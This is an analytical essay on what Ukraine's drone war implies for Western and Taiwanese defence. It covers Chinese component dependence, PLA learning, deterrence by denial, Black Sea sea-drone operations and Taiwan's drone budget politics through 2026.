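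Other parts have similar hidden dependencies. A Ukrainian flight controller may have a European processor and Japanese motion sensors, but the cheap chip that overlays speed and battery readings on the pilot's video comes only from China. Thermal lenses need germanium, and China controls over 80 percent of its production. Even a battery pack with Korean cells may contain Chinese material, because China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of its graphite for battery anodes.

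### Ukraine's dependence in late 2026

Ukraine has reduced its dependence on China since 2022, when 97 percent of its imported drones came from there. Ukrainian firms took over most of the assembly, and China's share of imported parts fell from nearly 90 percent by value in early 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025, according to the Snake Island Institute.

That fall probably overstates the change. European suppliers account for most of the rest, but Ukrainian firms also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, so some "European" parts may be Chinese. Non-Chinese parts also cost more. The institute estimates that they cost two to four times as much for some flight-controller components. If that held for all parts, China's 38 percent share by value would be 55 to 71 percent of the items.

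Ukraine's tax rules added to its dependence on Chinese parts. A 2023 law exempted finished drone parts from import duty and value-added tax, but manufacturers still paid tax on materials such as motor magnets, so importing a finished Chinese part could cost less than making one in Ukraine. Extending the exemption to these materials would be much quicker than opening a mine.

Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists*, reported on 30 September that drones developed in Ukraine still needed some Chinese components, but gave no newer percentage for them. Laichter also reported that Vyriy had unveiled a reconnaissance drone called Slavic, which the company says has about twice a Mavic's range. Seven military units had tested it, but Vyriy gave no price or production target.

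### What this means for Kirichenko's programme

This complicates Kirichenko's argument, because a Western country that matched Ukraine's output by buying the same parts would let Beijing slow or stop that country's production. The risk would be greatest in a war with China. China showed it was willing to disrupt production in October 2024, when it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, which then had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military. A shortage of parts made outside China has since delayed the Pentagon's first large order of attack drones.

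In The American Spectator, Kirichenko cites a report that China makes nearly 90 percent of key components for American defence start-ups, and a Pentagon warning that Beijing could shut down the Western drone industry "for a year". He does not explain how a country could match Ukraine's drone output without also depending on Chinese parts.

Getting enough components would be harder for Kirichenko's programme than paying for them. Even if avoiding Chinese parts tripled the price of the $3,000 P1-Sun interceptor, each kill would cost about $12,900 at a 70 percent success rate, little more than a third of the price of a $35,000 Geran. Making parts at home would also shorten the adaptation cycle, which is Kirichenko's main aim. Ukrainian firms that design their own flight controllers can test a change at the front within days, whereas waiting for a new imported version takes weeks or months.

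One proposed remedy is joint production among allies. CSIS suggests working with Australia on rare earths, Japan and South Korea on carbon fibre, and Canada on battery materials. Tollast wants Europe to make flight controllers at scale, and points to the Pentagon's use of guaranteed prices to support American magnet production. He expected American magnet production to meet only about 10 percent of the country's demand in 2025. Norway's large rare-earth deposit will not reach full operation before 2030. In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to build an American magnet supply, according to the *China-Taiwan Update, June 26, 2026* from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW).

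Stockpiles could help sooner. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets, carbon fibre and battery materials. This makes sense because drone designs change several times a year, so a stored flight controller may be obsolete when war comes, but magnet material will still be useful. By the calculation above, a year's supply of magnet material for seven million drones would be at most a few hundred tonnes. But most of it would have to come from China, which has required export licences for certain magnets since April 2025.

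Taiwan could replace some Chinese suppliers because it makes battery cells, processors and the precise mounts that steady a drone's camera. But a factory for older kinds of chips costs 20 percent more to run there than in China, and Taiwanese firms can pay up to ten times the Chinese price for video chips. Tollast expected Taiwan to make about 10,000 tactical drones in 2025, roughly as many as Ukraine was using every day by the end of that year. Taiwan is also a risky supplier for a Pacific war because the fighting could cut shipping routes when its customers needed parts.

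Kirichenko endorses none of these remedies. His CEPA article offers no solution to the supply problem, and his Spectator article calls only for investment in Ukraine's defence. Such investment could pay for the motor and battery plants that the Snake Island Institute recommends, though he does not say so. Tollast's interviewees warn that resilient supply chains will take years to build, so a government that waits to start building them until it has copied Ukraine's buying methods will be too late.

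### What China learns from the war

In the CEPA article, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, says that Russia "has formed a learning community" with China, Iran, North Korea and possibly others. He means that they share battlefield lessons, develop technology together and help each other evade sanctions. Kirichenko adopts the idea and warns that the United States may one day face the resulting weapons and tactics.

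In his Spectator article, Kirichenko uses a harsher phrase, "axis of evil". He writes that Ukrainian intelligence says Russia is helping North Korea build Shahed-type drones, and that Russia gave Yemen's Houthi rebels satellite data for attacks on shipping in 2024. Both examples show Russia helping smaller partners and offer little evidence about China. On China, he relies mainly on a Reuters report that Chinese officers had studied the war from close to the front, and on the investor Deborah Fairlamb, who says that Russia, China and North Korea share lessons.

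Reports in 2026 strengthened his case. Reuters reported that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had trained about 200 Russian personnel in late 2025, mainly in drone operations and mine clearing. In June the European Union's foreign policy chief said the EU had verified reports of such training. Beijing called them a "smear". In July The Economist reported, citing anonymous sources, that PLA soldiers had trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian military complex near Volgograd. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) expects the PLA to copy Russia selectively, because Russia has settled for a slow war of position and failed to control the Black Sea, and an invasion of Taiwan could not succeed under those conditions.

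Evidence of exchanges between Russia and China does not show that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia all learn from one another. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington counted more than 600 instances of security cooperation among the four countries between 2019 and 2025 (Washington Times, 2026). The count includes arms transfers, joint exercises and military exchanges, so it measures activity more than learning. Chivvis (2025), in *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia*, told a US congressional commission that talk of an axis risks exaggerating how closely the four work together. He spoke before the reports of training in China and Russia, but those reports concern only two of the countries.

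China may not be learning the right things from the war. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA interprets the war through its earlier plans. It had already invested in large, sophisticated drones and AI-coordinated swarms. The war in Ukraine has instead favoured masses of cheap, simple drones, and swarms have played little part. Yet in March 2026 the PLA's official newspaper argued that swarms were the next stage. State television showed the Atlas system, which can launch 48 drones from one vehicle and control 96 from one command post.

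One article in the newspaper praised Rubikon, Russia's specialised drone centre, for linking front-line units with the people who decide what to develop, but did not mention Rubikon's use of cheap drones. So the PLA had noticed the adaptation cycle that Kirichenko wants the West to copy. ISW doubts that the PLA can reproduce it. Xi Jinping has purged more than 100 senior officials since 2022, and officers have good reason not to depart from approved ideas.

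ISW relies largely on official media, journals and public information about purchases and exercises, and it does not claim to have surveyed everything. The Jamestown Foundation's *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow* warns against treating such writings as predictions of what the PLA will do. ISW fears that the PLA is underrating how cheap drones can exhaust costly interceptors, but Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes Chinese researchers studying Iran's use of this tactic. Tollast also mentions a reported Chinese order for a million small drones by 2026. ISW says that buying on Ukraine's scale would signal that the PLA was changing course, so this order, if real, would weaken its argument considerably.

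ISW also concedes that the PLA's approach may prove better. Kirichenko, too, calls autonomy essential. If he is right, the PLA has prepared early for the next stage of the drone war, and Taiwan and the United States can take less comfort from ISW's criticism.

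## What the drone war implies for deterring Russia and China

Kirichenko's advice to NATO and Taiwan is mostly about withstanding an attack, but a strong enough defence might also prevent one. For cheap drones to provide this deterrence by denial, four conditions have to hold:

1. The drones make the invasion likelier to fail.
2. The defender has enough of them when the attack begins.
3. The defender can replace and update them as the fighting uses them up.
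4. The attacker knows all this beforehand and believes it.

Kirichenko uses Ukraine's success in the Black Sea to argue for the first condition. He argues for the second by complaining that Taiwan plans too few drones, and for the third by calling for industrial depth. He leaves the fourth implicit, and never explains how Beijing would learn of Taiwan's strength or what would change its mind. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, addresses it more directly. The Defense Post reports that he wants China to wake up each day feeling that "today's just not the day to invade". A country can show how many drones it has through budgets and exercises, but it is harder to show how well they resist jamming, because an enemy who knows the details can prepare a countermeasure.

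In *Winning the Air Battle for Taiwan*, Lee (2023), then head of drone studies at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, objects that there is no evidence that this kind of defence deters anyone, since Russia occupied Ukrainian land and kept attacking. But Ukraine had no mass of drones in February 2022, and David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, blames the outbreak of war partly on Ukraine's inadequate preparation (Taipei Times, 2025). The war therefore doesn't show whether a large arsenal built in advance would have deterred Russia, though it does show that an invader who has got ashore or across a border may accept terrible losses rather than leave. Lee allows that cheap defences could make an invasion of Taiwan long and bloody, but that prospect may not deter China unless its leaders also expect the landing to fail.

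### NATO's airspace and the Baltic

On 10 September 2025, Russian attack drones entered Polish airspace. Kirichenko reports that within hours Ukrainian defence firms received a surge of European requests for interceptor drones and electronic warfare systems. He interprets the incursion as part of a campaign to probe NATO's defences and undermine support for Ukraine. He also sees it as a sign of weakness, because Russia was struggling to advance on the battlefield. He quotes nobody on Moscow's motives. The requests show how alarmed European governments were, but not how many interceptors they later bought.

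If Kirichenko is right about Russia's motives, interceptors would solve only part of the problem. They would keep Russia from using cheap drones to deplete NATO's stock of costly missiles, but Russia could still learn how quickly the allies detect an intruder and how their governments react. Russia can accept losing a few drones for that information. It has not invaded a NATO member, but the alliance's strength did not prevent this smaller violation.

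Kirichenko also uses the phrase "drone wall" for Europe's defences, although their job differs from that of the wall on Ukraine's front. By his account, Ukraine's wall stopped Russian mechanised assaults, so Moscow sent infantry instead. On a peacetime border, defenders first have to tell hostile drones from civilian traffic, so Europe immediately needs detection and cheap interceptors. If Russia invaded, a Ukrainian-style wall could prevent a quick armoured advance. But Ukraine built its wall during a long war, and a small Baltic state might not have that much time.

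Kirichenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Sea Drones Are Beating Russia*, quotes Serhii Kuzan, a former adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, as saying that the Baltic states, which have limited navies, could use Ukraine's experience with sea drones to counter Russian aggression at sea. Distance would help, since Russia's Baltic ports are much closer to these countries than Odesa is to Novorossiysk, which Ukrainian sea drones have attacked. Sea drones could threaten a landing or help to protect reinforcements arriving by ship, but the Baltic states also have land borders with Russia, and defending against a land attack would require other weapons.

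### The Black Sea as a blueprint

The same Pacific Forum paper, published in February 2025, presents the Black Sea campaign as a potential blueprint for Taiwan. Ukraine had lost most of its fleet when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in February 2022 it scuttled its only major warship so that Russia could not capture it. Its first sea drone attack on the port of Sevastopol, late that year, had little effect. The early boats were unreliable and often lost their connection, Reichardt writes in *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy*, a June 2026 paper from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu.

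Engineers improved the boats' range, speed and navigation, and Ukraine carried out 13 successful attacks in 2023. It later sent them in packs of up to 12. Reichardt estimates that each boat costs about $250,000, so a pack of 12 costs about $3 million, roughly the price of one Patriot missile.

Russia adapted too, and its helicopters became good at hunting the sea drones. In October 2024, Bailey and Kagan (2024) wrote in *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, that Ukraine had not yet found a way to counter the helicopters. Four months later, Kirichenko reported that sea drones armed with heat-seeking missiles had shot down two of them and damaged a third. In January 2025, other sea drones launched small attack drones at Russian air-defence systems worth $15–20 million each.

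Kirichenko overstates Ukraine's success when he writes that it managed to "cripple Russia's navy" and reclaimed control of its waters. Bailey and Kagan credit Ukraine with sinking about a third of the Black Sea Fleet, which is only one of Russia's fleets. Peter Roberto, writing for CEPA, says more cautiously that Ukraine claims to have sunk or disabled a third. Ukraine has made the western Black Sea too dangerous for Russian warships, but that is not the same as controlling it. Making the Taiwan Strait as dangerous for Chinese ships would be enough for Taiwan, which needs to stop them from crossing but doesn't need to control the Strait.

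Sea drones were only part of this campaign. Ukraine also sank the fleet's flagship with anti-ship missiles and drones, and attacked ships in port from the air. Even so, the campaign is Kirichenko's best evidence for the first condition. Russian captains now avoid waters where they expect to lose ships, and Ukraine's grain exports have resumed. Ukraine achieved this deterrence by denial during a war, whereas Taiwan hopes to achieve it before one starts.

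### Taiwan's drone plans

Kirichenko warned in the February paper that Taiwan's projected 3,200 drones by 2028 was a tiny number compared with Ukraine's goal of making one million in 2024. But this compares a planned stock with a year's output, and a country that makes a million drones and uses most of them may have few left at year's end.

Taiwan's drones also differ from Ukraine's. Aadil Brar, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a Taiwanese tender for 3,422 drones at about $210 million, with deliveries until 2028. This is probably the purchase behind Kirichenko's figure. Each drone would cost roughly $61,000, over a hundred times the advertised price of a Ukrainian FPV drone. Kirichenko was still right that Taiwan was buying too few, since the tender averages fewer than 1,000 a year and Ukraine acquired 100,000 in 2023.

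Taiwan has since planned for far more drones. In June 2026 the Cabinet proposed buying 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 sea drones by the end of 2031, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026). For 2027 alone it wants more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 sea drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). Brar gave the government's production goal as 180,000 drones a year by 2030, but by August 2026 the goal had risen to 100,000 a month, about half of them for export, according to IANS's *Taiwan building fleets of drones to repel Chinese invasion* (2026). The table converts these figures to yearly rates.

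| Plan or goal | What it counts | Drones per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 tender | Purchases to 2028 | Under 1,000 |
| Cabinet proposal, June 2026 | Purchases to the end of 2031 | About 39,000 |
| Cabinet plan for 2027 | One year's purchases | Over 40,700 |
| Production goal for 2030, as of 2025 | Factory capacity | 180,000 |
| Production goal for 2030, as of August 2026 | Factory output, half for export | 1.2 million |

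Taiwan's drone purchases for 2027 would last less than five days at the rate Ukraine was using drones in late 2025, about 9,000 a day. The comparison is harsh because the drones in the June proposal average about $31,000 each, so most can't be simple FPV models. The gap between purchases and production is more worrying. If Taiwan made 1.2 million drones a year and exported half, planned military orders would take up only about 7 percent of the remaining 600,000. Unless the armed forces order far more, the factories Taiwan would need in a war will depend on foreign customers in peacetime.

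### The fight over the money

Treston Wheat, a geopolitical risk consultant, told Kirichenko that Ukraine's drone lessons were "unlikely to be implemented" in Taiwan. He said that Taiwan's legislature leaned towards China and planned to cut defence spending, and that Taiwan was much less inclined than Ukraine to fight asymmetrically, meaning with cheap weapons that exploit a stronger enemy's weaknesses. Kirichenko then turns to analysts who think Taiwan must implement the lessons anyway, without addressing Wheat's doubt that it will.

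Wheat was right to expect trouble in the legislature, where the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and its smaller ally hold a majority. In May 2026, after 162 days of deadlock, the legislature cut a special defence budget from NT$1.25 trillion to NT$780 billion (about $25 billion), according to Chen, Kremer and Ocon (2026) in *Weekly Security Review*. The cuts fell on Taiwan's own arms industry. The opposition said it wanted to guard against corruption and that the government had not explained how it would spend the money. The ruling party accused the opposition of helping China, according to Breaking Defense's *Taiwan's parliament passes pared back supplementary defense budget* (2026).

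In August the legislature also rejected the Cabinet's drone budget, but it passed its own drone law by 60 votes to 50. The law provides NT$240 billion over six years, while the Cabinet had requested NT$210 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The Cabinet's plan covered only about five and a half years, so the yearly amounts are almost the same, NT$40 billion under the law and NT$39 billion under the Cabinet's plan.

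The main dispute was over how to release the money. The KMT preferred annual budgets, to keep the military from committing to drones that would be out of date on delivery. Cathy Fang of DSET, a government-funded research institute, replies in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) that the ministry could update each batch without a new budget vote every year. She says drones can change every three to six weeks, so a year's delay could mean missing eight to 17 rounds of improvement. Fang has the better argument, because steady funding is what allows Ukrainian units to change what they buy so often.

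President Lai Ching-te promulgated the law on 11 September. A supplementary budget with NT$55.9 billion for drones still needed the legislature's approval then, according to Taipei Times' *President promulgates defense autonomy legislation* (2026). Wheat's prediction was too pessimistic, since both camps now support buying drones in large numbers, but the politics he described has already delayed Taiwan by most of a year.

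The armed forces have meanwhile created units to use the drones. Reed (2026) reports in *Taiwanese Army Reform Update, Q1 2026* that two of the army's three planned drone battalions appeared to be active in the first half of 2026, and that a joint training command opened in April. The battalions work in five-person teams, each with one reconnaissance pilot and two FPV pilots. In July the navy put its coastal missiles, radars and uncrewed systems under a new Littoral Combat Command. Domino Theory noted that month that the command's strike and reconnaissance drones had not yet been ordered. Training people first is sensible, but it won't deter Beijing for long if the weapons don't arrive.

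### Surviving the first hours

Kirichenko's second Pacific Forum paper on Taiwan, from October 2025, is about defence against China's drones. He expects China to launch mass drone attacks from the opening hours of an invasion. Cheap decoys would run down Taiwan's stock of expensive interceptors, and China's high-cost missiles could then get through. Citing the Center for a New American Security, he adds that Chinese drone swarms could also overwhelm American forces in the region.

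Drawing on Kuzan, Kirichenko recommends a layered defence of conventional air-defence systems, electronic warfare, cheap interceptors and mobile teams. Bailey and Kagan explain that commanders assign each target the cheapest weapon that can destroy it, save the scarcest missiles for the hardest targets, and change the allocation as the attack develops. In Ukraine, the cheapest layer includes soldiers with rifles and shotguns.

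Taiwan's plans fit this advice less well than they fit the Black Sea blueprint. The defence ministry asked for three types of drone for reconnaissance and attack, but no interceptors. The new law allows other types, and a Taiwanese company displayed a model interceptor in September 2025. The supplementary budget also includes missiles to counter ballistic missiles. O'Connor reports that in October 2025 the air force asked suppliers about bird netting, tent pegs and bamboo as cheap protection against drones. Kirichenko's priority is the layer of defence that falls between these two in cost, which is hard to find in the budget plans.

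Kuzan also urges mass production and protection for infrastructure. Bailey and Kagan agree that what matters is the ability to produce millions of drones quickly, "not to have them warehoused in advance", because the drones used at the start of a war will probably be ineffective before it ends. But Taiwan, unlike Ukraine, can't bring in parts and weapons overland. The Washington Examiner's *What Taiwan can and can't learn from Ukraine* points out that Taiwan would probably have to fight with what it had at the start. Its factories would also be within range of Chinese missiles.

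Bailey and Kagan report that in Ukraine, software can change within days and electronics within weeks, but aircraft usually take months. Taiwan could therefore compromise by stockpiling airframes and motors while keeping the software and radios easy to replace. Kirichenko does not discuss this option, though it affects what "industrial depth" would mean on a blockaded island.

### How far the Strait resembles the Black Sea

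Kirichenko concedes that "not all lessons" transfer directly to Taiwan, but does not say which ones don't. The Strait is about 110 miles wide, too far for small quadcopters to reach China, but an invasion fleet would have to come to Taiwan, and Ukrainian sea drones have attacked a port nearly 600 kilometres from Odesa. Bailey and Kagan propose placing tens or hundreds of thousands of longer-range quadcopters on islands from Penghu, in the Strait, to southern Japan. These could not sink ships, but they could damage sensors and overwhelm defences, and enough damage to the right ships might force China to abandon a landing. However, ships make excellent jamming platforms, so China's fleet could jam the drones' radio links.

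China's size is a more serious problem. Turkey closed its straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships in 2022, which kept Russia from replacing its Black Sea losses with ships from other fleets. China could concentrate its whole navy against Taiwan and has far more industry than Russia to replace losses. Sinking a third of one fleet might not stop it, so Taiwan would have to disable enough of the vessels carrying troops before they reached shore. The Cabinet's 1,320 sea drones would make 110 packs of 12, a considerable threat to a landing force, but the 100 planned for 2027 would make only eight.

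Reichardt's paper, written while he was an intern at the center, also considers a quarantine, in which China's coast guard would inspect ships bound for Taiwan's ports, and a full blockade, in which its navy would cut the island off. He argues that sea drones, combined with aircraft and artillery in a "layered denial strategy", could disrupt a blockade as well as a landing, and give American help time to arrive.

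The argument is convincing for an invasion, but much less so for a quarantine. Ukraine was already at war when it attacked Russian ships. If Taiwan blew up a Chinese coast guard vessel that was inspecting cargo, it would have fired first, and Reichardt notes that foreign governments would find it harder to justify intervening against such limited coercion. His paper also isn't independent support for Kirichenko, because Reichardt cites him for the number of Russian ships hit and even for the warning that China's navy is far stronger than Russia's.

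Petraeus and his co-author, Clara Kaluderovic, think the system behind Ukraine's drones matters more than their number. In a July 2026 article for Foreign Affairs, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Patraeus* (2026), they argue that the drones are effective at scale because this system connects sensors, engineers, commanders and the people who fire the weapons. They warn that strategists may see in Ukraine "little more than a catalog of weapons to buy". Kirichenko's comparison of 3,200 drones with a million could lead readers to make that mistake, although his later writing on procurement comes close to their view.

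Taiwan's budgets partly support Petraeus and Kaluderovic's argument. The budget the opposition passed in May left out joint command-and-control systems along with the drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Opposition delays review of Cabinet's NT$210 billion drone procurement bill* (2026). The Cabinet's September request set aside NT$900 million for a network to give front-line troops a shared picture of the battlefield, less than 2 percent of what it wanted for drones. Software costs less than hardware, and other budgets may pay for more of it, so the ratio alone doesn't prove neglect. Petraeus and Kaluderovic want Taiwan to adapt Ukraine's system to an island, but they don't say how much of it would survive an opening missile bombardment.
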